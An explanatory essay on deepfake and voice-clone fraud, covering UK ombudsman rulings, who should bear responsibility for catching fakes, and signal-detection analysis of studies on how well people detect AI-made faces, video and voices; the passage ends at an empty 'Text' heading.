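# Moving safety responsibility from users to systems when people cannot tell AI from real

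## Who is expected to catch a fake

People often cannot tell AI-generated images, video, voices and text from real ones. Fraudsters use these fakes to impersonate relatives, executives and celebrities, and some AI systems can pass as a person throughout a conversation. Protection against such deception has mostly depended on whether the end user (the person who sees the content, takes the call or makes the payment) notices that something is wrong. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, raise a related problem because many of them wait for a person's approval before doing anything risky. Moving safety responsibility from users to systems means shifting some of this checking, or some of the cost when it fails, to the organisations that carry the content, move the money or build the AI.

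### A faked advert and £25,600

In 2024 a customer of the British bank Halifax saw an online advert in which a well-known entrepreneur offered to help people earn a monthly income from cryptocurrency. The advert was a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The customer is identified only as Mrs K in *DRN-5746207*, an early 2026 decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK body that settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. She clicked the advert's link and sent six payments to four payees between 23 July and 5 September. One payment of £5,000 was returned, and four days later she sent the same amount to the same payee. She lost £25,600 in all and received £13.02 from the scammers as supposed returns.

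Mrs K had doubts. When she asked for details of other clients, the scammer said they were confidential. When she challenged him about calling from different numbers, he said it was cheaper that way. She hesitated to borrow money to invest, and he told her that this is what rich people do. She realised what had happened only when he wanted more money before she could make a withdrawal.

Halifax refunded half of every payment except the last one, of £1,000, which it had not considered. Mrs K wanted the rest. The ombudsman, Paula Lipkowska, kept the 50/50 split and added £500, plus interest, for the final payment, so the bank and Mrs K each bore £12,800 of the loss.

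### Everyone who could have stopped it

Mrs K is the obvious person to catch the fake, because only she saw the advert, heard the callers and knew why she was taking out loans. But several organisations handled parts of the fraud too.

The advert reached her through a platform, a service that carries other people's content, messages or advertisements. A platform can refuse an advert or take it down. The consumer site MoneySavingExpert (2026), whose founder Martin Lewis is often the subject of such fakes, lists Google, X, Facebook, Yahoo, MSN News, Instagram and WhatsApp among the places where they appear. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who works on detecting fakes, argued at a US Senate hearing that platforms' algorithms also amplify this material because the companies make money from it (Hendrix, 2024).

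Telephone companies carried the calls from changing numbers, but their role matters more in voice-cloning fraud, where the number on the screen can be false. In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, an American, answered a call that showed her daughter's number and heard what sounded like her daughter, in tears after a car accident. A supposed lawyer then wanted $15,000 for bail. VSquare reports that Brightwell withdrew the cash and handed it over in a box. Both the voice and the number misled her. KEYT describes the technique used to fake the number, caller ID spoofing, which makes a call appear to come from a number the victim knows. The person answering cannot check where a call really started, but a telephone company may be able to.

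Halifax, as the sending bank, saw the amounts and the succession of payees, and could have warned her, delayed the payments or refused them. The payees' own banks could have noticed the incoming money and frozen it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1566* (2026) records a voice-cloning case in Indore, India, in which a man lost about $2,000 and police reported a freeze on the recipient accounts. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes a theft of €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank. Its chairman ordered the transfers after receiving a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the parent company's chief executive, and then a call in the cloned voice of a senior lawyer. Although he had not caught the fake, Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted other banks and authorities, and cooperation between China, Portugal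 and Italy recovered about €53 million.

The last party is the developer, the organisation that builds and releases an AI model or system. A developer can limit whose face or voice its tool will imitate, or put a hidden mark in the output for others to look for. Money.ca reports that voice cloning currently costs less than $5 a month and often needs about 30 seconds of audio. Farid also lists search engines, cloud hosts and domain name services among those who fuel harmful deepfakes. In Mrs K's case one could add the lenders, who received loan applications that the scammer had coached her to falsify.

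The platform could see the video but not the payments, and Halifax could see only the payments. This partly explains why the job of catching a fake falls to the end user, who sees both.

### Three meanings of responsibility

People who argue over who is "responsible" for a loss like this one can mean three different things. The first is the task of checking whether an item is genuine. The second is the legal duty, under a statute, contract or code, to take precautions that make harm less likely. The third is bearing the financial loss. These often fall on the same party, but Mrs K's case shows that they need not.

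Halifax had signed up to a voluntary code on authorised push payment scams, in which a customer is tricked into sending money from their own account. Under the code, a bank had to reimburse the customer unless, among other exceptions, the customer had no reasonable basis for believing that the payee and the investment were legitimate. The investigator who first reviewed the complaint thought Mrs K should have researched the celebrity's connection with the scheme. Lipkowska, the ombudsman, disagreed, finding that such videos can be so believable that it was understandable for Mrs K to accept this one as authentic and look no further. But Mrs K had also borrowed to invest, gone along with advice to mislead lenders and her bank, and kept paying after she failed to get the reassurance she had asked for. Because these facts counted against her, Lipkowska reached the same decision as the investigator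 on who should bear the loss.

The loss can also shift without any change in who has to check for a fake. Halifax agreed to pay £500 towards the last payment, but that money came long after the event and changed nobody's duties. Newer UK rules, in force since October 2024, do the same on a larger scale by making reimbursement the norm for many such scams. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5598937* concerns a payment covered by these rules. The payment firm Zempler wanted to refuse a refund because its customer, Mr C, had been suspicious of the number that called him and, in its view, should have seen through the call. An investigator found no gross negligence and recommended that Zempler reimburse him, less a permitted excess. Mr C still had to judge the call on his own, although the rules had changed who would pay if he got it wrong.

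Halifax accepted that it had not met the code's standards for firms, and paid half. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5746133*, a Co-operative Bank customer, Mr D, bore the whole loss, although the ombudsman thought the bank should have intervened more than it did. A deepfake of a celebrity had led him to send over £400,000 to an account in his own name elsewhere, from which the scammers took the money. The ombudsman concluded that more questions would not have stopped the scam, because Mr D had given misleading answers to the ones he got. For example, he said no when asked whether he had seen an investment offer on social media fronted by a celebrity. The code did not cover the transfers either, because they went to his own account.

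A proposal to "make the banks responsible" can therefore mean any of three different policies. A refund rule does not itself detect fakes, though it may give a bank a reason to try. A duty to monitor payments may not help a victim if the bank's breach of that duty made no difference to the outcome.

### Why the end user is the default

The ordinary contract between a bank and its customer partly determines who is expected to catch a fake. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank*, summarised in UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must carry out its customer's instruction promptly if the account is in credit and the two have not agreed otherwise. The duty is strict, and the bank need not consider whether the payment is wise or risky. This is sensible, since few people would want a bank to second-guess every transfer. But the bank sees no difference between an instruction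 that a fraudster has talked someone into and one the customer has thought through, and under the contract it must carry out both. American law draws a similar line. *Banks Say You Authorized It* (Thoelcke, 2026) explains that federal rules protect customers whose money is stolen, but not those who are deceived into authorising a payment.

Public advice also leaves it to individuals to catch fakes. The Financial Ombudsman Service received about 31,300 fraud and scam complaints in 2025, around 20,000 of them from people who had authorised the payment, and it told the public to stop and think before sending money. After a retired engineer in Surrey lost £20,000 to a deepfake of Martin Lewis on Facebook, the local police and crime commissioner urged people to question everything (Burns, 2026, *Surrey man loses £20,000 in deepfake scam*). A British government campaign, which Wrotham Parish Council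 passed on to its residents, is called "Stop, Think Fraud".

The same campaign also encourages people to report suspicious emails, and the public has sent in more than 41 million reports since 2020. These reports show that many people notice fakes, but they don't prove that people can rely on vigilance to protect themselves. A few alert recipients can protect everyone else by reporting a fake, whereas self-protection requires every recipient to be alert every time. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Phishing Defenses* quotes the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber security agency, as saying that criminals need only one person in an organisation to fall for a ruse. The agency adds that for ordinary staff, "being able to spot a phish is not their job."

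### What the default assumes about judgment

"Check before you click" works only if people can tell a fake from the real thing, and test results give little reason to think they can. They must also be paying attention at the right moment. NCSC's *Phishing attacks*, guidance for organisations on fraudulent emails, says that no training can teach people to spot every attempt, and that staff who examined every email in depth would have no time left for their work. It also says that blame doesn't help, because people click for reasons such as stress or a busy day, which the threat of punishment doesn't change. The guidance concerns email at work, but the point about attention also applies to a frightened parent on the telephone.

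A further, less noticed assumption is that the person can turn a suspicion into a real check. Mrs K was suspicious repeatedly, but each time she put her question to the scammer. The Financial Ombudsman Service describes a similar case, in which Dawn received messages about an urgent bill, apparently from her daughter, and asked her daughter to call. The sender replied that the microphone on a temporary phone was broken. Dawn's bank then refused a refund on the ground that she had taken no steps to verify who was writing. She had tried to verify it by asking for a call, but through a channel the fraudster controlled. No AI was involved in Dawn's case, and voice cloning makes the problem worse because a fraudster could now make the call she asked for.

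Experienced people can be fooled too. The Fideuram chairman, who was fooled, ran a private bank. This is hard to fit into the rules, as Mrs K found. The code protected "vulnerable" customers, those who could not reasonably have been expected to protect themselves against that particular scam. Lipkowska accepted that deepfakes make it very hard for people to know what is genuine, and concluded that Mrs K was at no great disadvantage compared with others. On this reading, if hardly anyone can spot the fake, no one is especially vulnerable to it. Mrs K's questions to the scammer counted against her here too, as a sign that she could recognise red flags.

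Experts disagree about how much to ask of the public. At the Senate hearing, Farid warned that telling consumers to look for flaws such as malformed hands gives them a false sense of security. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, called user education "sadly the most important thing", but he also wanted companies to answer for products that are overwhelmingly likely to be used for harm. Farid also gives the public advice. KEYT reports that he tells people to stop trying to judge the voice in a suspected scam call and look instead for urgency, secrecy and demands for large sums. Lipkowska held Mrs K to something like that standard. It is fairer than expecting people to detect the fake itself, because those signs remain however good the imitation becomes, but it still relies on a person under pressure. Schiffrin and Marwick go further in a policy brief on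 deepfake financial fraud, calling for a shift from individual responsibility to institutional accountability.

Mr D's case shows the risk of giving the end user no role in catching fakes. His bank could not see the celebrity advert, so it had to ask him about it, and the reliability of its check depended on his answer.

### Judging content and approving actions

In the cases so far, the end user judges whether a video, voice or message is real, or whether a conversation partner is an AI agent posing as a person. Users also have to make judgments when an AI agent works for them. A coding agent about to delete a folder, or an office agent about to send a payment, stops until someone clicks "approve", an arrangement known as a human in the loop. The request is genuine, but the person has to decide whether the action is safe, sometimes with less information than the agent has.

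The parties also change. The platform and the telephone company mostly drop out, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own work or service, comes in. The end user must still find a rare bad item among many harmless ones, and others can still point to the user's click later as consent. Here too, the three meanings of responsibility can apply to different parties. A company can give an employee the task of approving an agent's actions while the company keeps the legal duty to use the agent safely, and a customer who never saw the request may bear the loss.

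Whether it is still reasonable to rely on end users depends first on whether they can tell fakes from real items and dangerous actions from safe ones, which takes care to measure. If they do badly, training, warnings or an outside check might restore their judgment. If those fail, the case for moving responsibility depends on what platforms, banks and developers can catch themselves. The legal questions are which liability rule gives the right party a reason to act, how to share losses from payment fraud, and what legal duties platforms and developers already have. Claims that a human is in the loop need a separate test before anyone can decide which kinds of responsibility should move, and when.

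## Measuring whether people can tell

To measure whether people can tell fakes from real items, researchers have to count both the fakes people miss and the real items they call fake. Headlines often give only the share of fakes caught. That number means little by itself, because someone who calls every video fake will catch every fake without being able to tell fakes from real videos.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

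The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that a judge flags as fake. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine items that the judge flags as fake. The same two rates apply to a person who approves an AI agent's actions, with dangerous actions in place of fakes.

A viewer who has no idea which clips are fake and flags a quarter of all clips at random will catch about 25% of the fakes and wrongly flag about 25% of the real clips. A viewer who tosses a coin for each clip will get about 50% on both. Guessing therefore has no fixed hit rate, and the sign of guessing is that the hit rate (H) equals the false-alarm rate (F).

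The simplest score that uses both rates is balanced accuracy, the average of H and 1 − F (the share of genuine items that the judge recognises as genuine). A judge who guesses will score about 50%, whether they tend to call items AI or real.

Psychologists often prefer a measure called sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime". It comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. The impressions from real clips form a bell curve. Those from fakes form another bell curve of the same width, which sits further along the scale if the viewer has any ability. The viewer sets a threshold and calls everything beyond it fake. H is then the part of the fakes' curve that lies beyond the threshold, and F is the part of the real clips' curve that does. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

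d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A viewer who becomes more suspicious lowers the threshold, which raises both H and F but leaves d′ unchanged. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell, and *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* treats 3 as close to perfect.

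The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures a judge's leaning towards one answer. When the judge is looking for fakes, a positive c means a leaning towards "real" and a negative c means a leaning towards "fake". Both formulas fail for a judge with no false alarms, because z(0) is infinite. Researchers then adjust the counts slightly. The neuroscience paper *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* does this with a standard correction.

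### A worked example: DF26

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on videos from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Each of these videos shows one person speaking in public, for example at a podium or in a studio. The volunteers were students, mostly from technical universities. In each session, a volunteer labelled 30 muted five-second clips as real or fake and could replay each one up to ten times. Fifteen were fake, though the researchers did not disclose this. Ten clips came from DF26 and ten each from two other collections, CelebDF++ and DeepSpeak v2. The researchers collected 232 sessions and, because they did not record identities, estimated from the timing of the sessions that 118 people took part.

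The volunteers caught 52.6% of the DF26 fakes and recognised 76.0% of the real clips. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% near chance, and the paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". But these volunteers flagged only 24.0% of the real clips, so if they had been guessing they would have caught about 24% of the fakes too. They caught more than twice that. Balanced accuracy is (52.6 + 76.0) / 2, or about 64%, and sensitivity is

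d′ = z(0.526) − z(0.240) = 0.065 − (−0.706) ≈ 0.77

Under the theory's assumptions, a viewer with this d′ who saw one fake and one real clip side by side would pick out the fake about 71% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but it is still poor protection against fraud.

The average also hides large differences between generators. The table compares results for all the DF26 fakes, for two of the DF26 generators and for the older collections. The last two columns are calculated from the rates that Shykula and colleagues report.

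| Fakes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF26, all generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 64% | 0.77 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 image-to-video | 25.2% | 24.0% | 51% | 0.04 |
| DF26, Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 24.0% | 76% | 1.43 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 27.2% | 71% | 1.13 |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 24.5% | 75% | 1.35 |

The clips made by LTX 2.3, an open-source model from Lightricks, were the ones people could not tell from real footage. The model made each clip by continuing the first frame of a real video. People flagged these clips as fake in 27 of 107 answers, almost exactly the rate at which they flagged real ones. Shykula and colleagues make the same comparison and conclude that people flagged the clips about as often as expected for fakes that look just like real footage. The clips were, however, among the easier fakes for detection software to catch. With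 only 107 answers, the true rate at which people flag them could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 34%, so people may still have a slight ability to tell them from real footage.

People did much better on CelebDF++, which contains face swaps and animated faces, than on DF26, although they were no better at recognising its real videos. The criterion c, which measures bias towards answering "real", is about 0.02 for CelebDF++ and 0.32 for DF26. The difference probably arose because the DF26 fakes looked more like real clips, so more of them fell on the "real" side of the same threshold. Viewers could hardly have used a different threshold for each collection, because the clips came in random order within each session.

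The 52.6% is slightly uncertain, because the paper's counts for the separate generators add up to 588 correct answers out of 1,151, or 51.1%. That figure would put d′ at about 0.73.

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew a more optimistic conclusion from almost the same results in *Is this real?*. They showed 1,901 undergraduates 70 short videos, half of them deepfakes. The students caught 50% of the fakes and recognised 75% of the real videos, a d′ of about 0.67. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues call this ability "rather good". In their other experiment, which used still images of faces, 2,203 students performed at chance, catching 31% of the fake faces and wrongly flagging 33% of the real ones.

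### How common fakes are

Someone who suspects a video needs to know how likely it is that the suspicion is right. This depends on the viewer's ability and also on the base rate, the share of fakes among everything the person sees. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set this out with Bayes' rule. If π is the base rate, then

share of flagged items that are fake = Hπ / [Hπ + F(1 − π)]

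At DF26's rates, about 69% of the clips that viewers flag are fake when half the clips in a test are fake. If only one clip in 1,000 is fake, a set of 100,000 contains 100 fake clips and 99,900 real ones. Viewers flag about 53 of the fakes and about 23,976 of the real clips, so only about 0.2% of the clips they flag are fake. If viewers decide that a clip is real, the chance that it is fake falls only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,600.

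Catching more of the fakes would not help much here. Even at the higher hit rate for CelebDF++, only 0.3% of flagged clips are fake, because real clips far outnumber fakes. For half the flags to be right at DF26's hit rate, viewers could flag only about one real clip in 1,900, but they flagged about one in four.

Nobody has a single base rate for the whole internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that deepfakes might be fewer than one in a million videos, but it long predates current generators. The rate also varies greatly between situations. An advert like the one Mrs K saw is much more likely to be fake than a random holiday video, which is probably real. Farid's advice to look for signs of a scam instead of judging the voice therefore makes statistical sense, because those signs indicate situations in which fakes are common.

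### Why laboratory scores can mislead

In most of these tests, people know that some of the items are fake. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, reports an experiment by Kober, Streit and Wood that suggests how much this knowledge can affect their accuracy. Twenty-one women held text conversations with either an AI or a human experimenter. When they knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI, they identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% when they did not know.

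The experiment is very small, so the size of the gap between the two conditions is uncertain. Ramos computes margins of error from the number of judges. If each figure rests on all 21 women, that method gives overlapping ranges of about 65% to 95% for the informed condition and 32% to 71% for the uninformed one. The direction of the gap is still plausible, because a person who has no reason to wonder whether the partner is an AI will not look for signs of one.

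Lewis and colleagues found a similar result in a larger experiment with 1,093 people in Britain. They showed some participants five videos of the actor Tom Cruise, the fourth of which was a deepfake. Of the viewers who were given no warning, 32.9% later said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of a group that saw only authentic videos. The deepfake viewers might have done better if asked directly whether each video was fake, but people aren't asked that when a video appears in their social media feed.

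The share of fakes in a test also affects how well people detect them. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, who trained 30 undergraduates to recognise fraudulent emails. The students knew that they were in a phishing study but not how common the attacks would be. They detected malicious emails less accurately when only 1% of the emails were malicious than when the share was higher. This should worry anyone who relies on people to approve an AI agent's actions, because nearly every request may be harmless.

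People in a deepfake test probably expect many fakes. Nobody told volunteers in the DF26 sessions that 15 of the 30 clips were real, yet the number they called real clustered around 15. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people could test themselves on images. Visitors called 63% of images fake at the start, but this tendency weakened after a few images.

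The 0.2% figure above is therefore only an illustration, because a person who hardly ever meets a fake would probably raise fewer false alarms than the DF26 volunteers did. Suppose such a person has the same d′ of 0.77 but flags only 1% of real clips. They would wrongly flag far fewer real clips than the volunteers did, but they would catch only about 6% of the fakes. If one clip in 1,000 is fake, still only about 0.6% of the clips they flag would be fake.

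Laboratory tests can also underestimate how well people detect AI-generated media. A silent five-second clip leaves out the voice, the match between lips and speech, and anything odd in what the speaker says. The person in the clip is often a stranger, and the viewer cannot look up the story or call someone to ask. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) points out that most experiments test individuals in isolation on a fixed set of items. The paper looks at a Reddit forum where people work out together whether an item is AI-made.

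Researchers also tend to choose difficult fakes. Kamali and colleagues generated more than 3,000 images and kept the 450 that looked most convincing. Their main analysis also excluded any image that more than 90% of people had judged correctly. Even so, participants caught 76% of the fakes and recognised 74% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ of about 1.35. Among those who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with the 1% or so expected from guessing.

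These distortions do not predictably cancel out. A frightened parent on the telephone may have much more to go on than a silent five-second clip, and may know the voice well, but unlike a participant in an experiment, is not expecting a fake.

### Checking a claim of "no better than chance"

1. Find the false-alarm rate. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* tested people with exceptional face-recognition skills, who caught 41% of synthetic faces. Their d′ was 0.02, so they were guessing. Ordinary participants caught about 30%, with a d′ near −0.5. A negative d′ is worse than guessing, and here it means that people accepted synthetic faces as real more readily than they accepted actual photographs.

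2. Check what counts as a "hit". In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, a hit is a human voice that a listener calls human. Swapping the categories in this way leaves d′ unchanged but turns every hit rate into something else. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) also counts authentic clips as the positive class, so its "false positives" are fakes that people accepted. Despite the title, its 24 participants were right 80.8% of the time.

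3. See what happened to the "don't know" answers. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports that readers identified only 43.0% of AI-altered posts, which sounds worse than a coin toss. But readers called these posts AI 276 times and human 275 times, and the remaining answers were "don't know". They called human-written posts human three times as often as AI. Among readers who made up their minds, H was therefore about 50% and F about 25%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.7.

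4. Work out what the scoring rule demands. When Lewis and colleagues warned viewers that at least one of the five Tom Cruise videos was fake, only 21.6% picked the deepfake and nothing else. To do that, a viewer has to judge all five videos correctly. Someone with DF26's rates, judging each clip separately, would manage it about 18% of the time, so a low score on this rule is compatible with some real ability.

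5. Count the judges. A small study can fail to show that people beat chance even when they do. Ramos lists 17 studies that expressed doubt that people did better than chance, and the accuracy in one of them was 67%. That study had six judges, who assessed half-marathon training plans. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 90%.

6. Look at the spread as well as the average. In the video experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, individual scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy on single AI images in the study by Kamali and colleagues ran from 32% to 99%. A fraudster who can choose among many fakes will use the convincing ones, so the average may understate the danger.

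7. Find out when the fakes were made, which can be years before the paper came out. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues published in January 2026, but their videos came from the 2020 DFDC collection and their faces from StyleGAN2, an older image generator.

8. Compare the test with the situation in question. It should use the same medium, since *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* found no significant relationship between how well people judged faces and how well they judged voices. It also matters whether participants knew to expect fakes, how many they saw, and whether they could check with anyone else. A test in which alert students watch silent clips, half of them fake, cannot settle whether a bank customer should have recognised a cloned voice on the telephone.

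## Test results for AI content and AI agents

Reviews that combine many experiments find that people identify AI-made content with about 55% accuracy on average, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Results in individual experiments ranged from no better than guessing to more than 80% accuracy. Newer generators did not always produce fakes that were harder to spot.

### What the reviews mean by "at chance"

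*As good as chance* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found that people told fakes from real content with an average accuracy of 55.54%. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so the figure doesn't cover newer fakes.

They call this performance "consistently at chance level", meaning that the interval around each average, the range of true values that the data leave plausible, includes 50%. The overall interval runs from 48.9% to 62.1%. For audio, which had only eight results, it runs from 38% to 83%. That range is consistent with guessing but also with judging four clips in five correctly, so it doesn't prove that people were guessing. It is that wide because the studies were too few or too inconsistent to settle the question.

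Another review found almost the same accuracy but reached the opposite conclusion. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of still images of faces, with 13,197 participants. Accuracy averaged 56.1%, and they had enough evidence to rule out 50% and conclude that people perform above chance. They still advise caution about whether 56.1% is of any practical use.

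Diel and colleagues also calculated an odds ratio. They convert it into a 39% probability of detecting a deepfake, which they describe as worse than chance. Without a false-alarm rate, that figure cannot show whether people were guessing.

Ramos did not pool the results of the 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 because the studies were too different from one another. Their results range from 28% to 100%, and both extremes come from very small groups. Twenty university language instructors recognised 28% of machine translations, and two poetry experts both identified the AI-written poem.

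Some of the 30 studies produced more than one result, which gave Ramos 34 estimates. Eight were clear successes, with intervals entirely above 50%: all three voice estimates, three of the seven image estimates and only two of the 24 text estimates. One estimate had an interval entirely below 50%. The other 25 are inconclusive, partly because Ramos's method produces wide intervals.

*As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 1,276 people could tell real from synthetic images, silent videos, audio clips and videos with sound, shown in a layout that imitated a news feed. The fakes came from tools publicly available at the time. Accuracy ranged from 49.4% for images to 54.5% for videos with sound. Participants identified 38.8% of the synthetic items and wrongly flagged 35.4% of the authentic ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.09.

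The video and audio scores are lower than those in most earlier studies, and Cooke and colleagues suspect that the feed-like conditions were responsible. Accuracy on the same 30 videos was 50.7% without sound and 55.9% with it. Familiarity with the subject did not help. People who said they knew a lot about synthetic media scored 51.9%, and people who had never heard of it scored 51.1%.

### Faces

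Two face tests reported in early 2026 had very different results. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes one by UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University. The researchers removed images with obvious flaws, then asked 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers" with exceptional face-recognition ability, to judge faces one at a time. People of average ability did only slightly better than chance, and beSpacific's *Can you detect an AI generated face?* gives the usual score as around 11 out of 20.

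The super-recognisers did slightly better than ordinary participants, though the two groups' scores overlapped. The super-recognisers seem to have gained their advantage by noticing that AI faces are unusually symmetrical and well proportioned. Gilbert says the most advanced systems made these faces, but Academic Jobs names the generator as StyleGAN2, an older model that Pehlivanoglu and colleagues also used.

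People did far better against newer tools in the other test, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026). Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits, with fakes made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Average accuracy was 85.2%, and half of the participants scored 90% or more. A reanalysis, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), reports that people correctly identified 84.7% of the fakes and 85.7% of the real photographs. These rates give a d′ of about 2.1, by far the highest for any still images covered here. People correctly identified fewer of the ChatGPT-4o portraits (80.4%) than of the Imagen 3 ones (88.9%).

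The removal of flawed images probably explains part of the gap between the two tests, and the type of generator may explain more of it. People have often judged StyleGAN2 faces to be more real than photographs of real people, an effect researchers call hyperrealism. But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* used faces from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that builds a picture by gradually removing noise, and found that people called the real faces real more often than the generated ones. The paper suggests this may be because diffusion models make more varied and distinctive faces, or because its faces were racially diverse, whereas the best-known hyperrealism experiment used only White faces.

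Amy Dawel, a psychologist on the Australian team, warns that people who have played with ChatGPT or DALL·E become too confident, even though other systems make more realistic faces. If she is right, the 85% may reflect how well people recognise popular tools, and fraudsters can use other ones.

Even a popular tool can produce more convincing images when it copies a particular person. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's images of celebrities from photographs, even though the researchers showed the images at a good size and barred mobile phones. ChatGPT worked from a picture of the face. The researchers suspect that images of more famous celebrities are more convincing, since the training data probably contain more photographs of them. Knowing a celebrity's face well may therefore offer little protection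 against an advert like the one that deceived Mrs K, though hers was a video.

### Video

People have a limited ability to recognise AI-made video. In tests with DF26, the 2026 collection of fake public speakers, people had a d′ of about 0.77. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, found a similar result with ordinary scenes such as cooking. They made clips with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, matched each one with real footage on the same topic, and kept the pairs that worked best in a pilot test. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched nine AI clips and nine real ones without sound. They were right 62.5% of the time, with a d′ of 0.66 and almost no bias towards answering "AI" or "real". Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%.

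Xue and colleagues also asked people beforehand how many clips they would get right. The average prediction was 62%, almost exactly the average result, which complicates the common claim that people are overconfident about spotting AI. Many individuals predicted far too high or too low, but the errors cancelled out. As a group, people overrated themselves only relative to others, placing themselves on average at about the 63rd percentile of American adults. People who felt more certain about individual clips than their accuracy justified were also more willing to share the clips and more likely to call them human-made.

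Whether viewers recognise an AI-generated clip can depend more on how it was made than on when. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) compared three methods using Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE. Viewers recognised 79% of clips animated from a still image, 49% of outpainted clips, in which a model extends real footage beyond its original frame, and 43% of clips made from a text description alone. They also wrongly flagged 36% of the real footage, which gives d′ values of about 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively.

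This ranking conflicts with DF26, where the clips viewers could not tell from real footage were the ones LTX 2.3 made from a real first frame. Both projects used a model from Lightricks, but the versions and scenes differed. Sarfraz and colleagues found that the subject also mattered, as viewers often mistook real footage of natural environments for AI. A court deciding whether people can spot AI video would need to ask which model made the video, what starting material it used and what scene it showed.

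### Voices

The largest test of voices is an online game described in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments of single English clips, about half of them fakes made by 138 speech systems. Players correctly identified 71.2% of the fakes and 64.1% of the real recordings. Showing players the correct answer after every clip raised their scores slightly, but presenting easily recognised systems less often lowered their scores.

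Müller and Choong compare these results with a 2021 version of the game, in which 472 players faced 13 systems. Those players caught 72.9% of the fakes and recognised 72.7% of the real clips. Because the share of fakes caught barely changed, Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech but have come to distrust genuine speech.

Signal detection analysis suggests that listeners became both more suspicious and less able to tell fake clips from real ones between 2021 and 2026. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. If it had stayed at the 2021 level, listeners would have caught about 80% of the fakes at the 2026 false-alarm rate. The comparison is only approximate because the two games used different clips.

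Fakes from the systems that a fraudster could most easily rent were the hardest to detect. Players caught 61.3% of fakes from commercial services (d′ of about 0.65), compared with 75.4% from an older family of systems.

Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to real fraud in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, though the result is less certain. They wrote four openings for scam calls, about bank fraud, tax, a lottery and a prize. Two men and two stock voices from the speech service Play.ht each read all four. Twenty-two Americans heard all 16 clips, each 10 to 15 seconds long, and labelled them "AI", "human" or "unsure". They were right 37.5% of the time, with a d′ near zero.

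Bhatti and colleagues counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so 50% is the wrong baseline for their claim that this result is reliably worse than random guessing. A listener with no ability to tell the difference who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would score 37.5%. The d′ near zero is the more useful result, but it comes from only 22 listeners and four voices.

The reasons listeners gave partly explain why they did badly. They took "um", pauses and stumbles as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the script for both the human and synthetic voices. They also distrusted smooth, clear or monotonous voices, some of which were human. The clips that men had recorded were scam calls too, so a listener who correctly answered "human" would still have been dealing with a fraudster.

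None of the voices imitated anyone the listeners knew. When Sharon Brightwell answered the call about her daughter's supposed accident, she had to decide whether the voice was her daughter's, and people can mistake a fake for someone they know even if it sounds slightly artificial. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often people correctly match two genuine recordings of the same speaker.

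### Text

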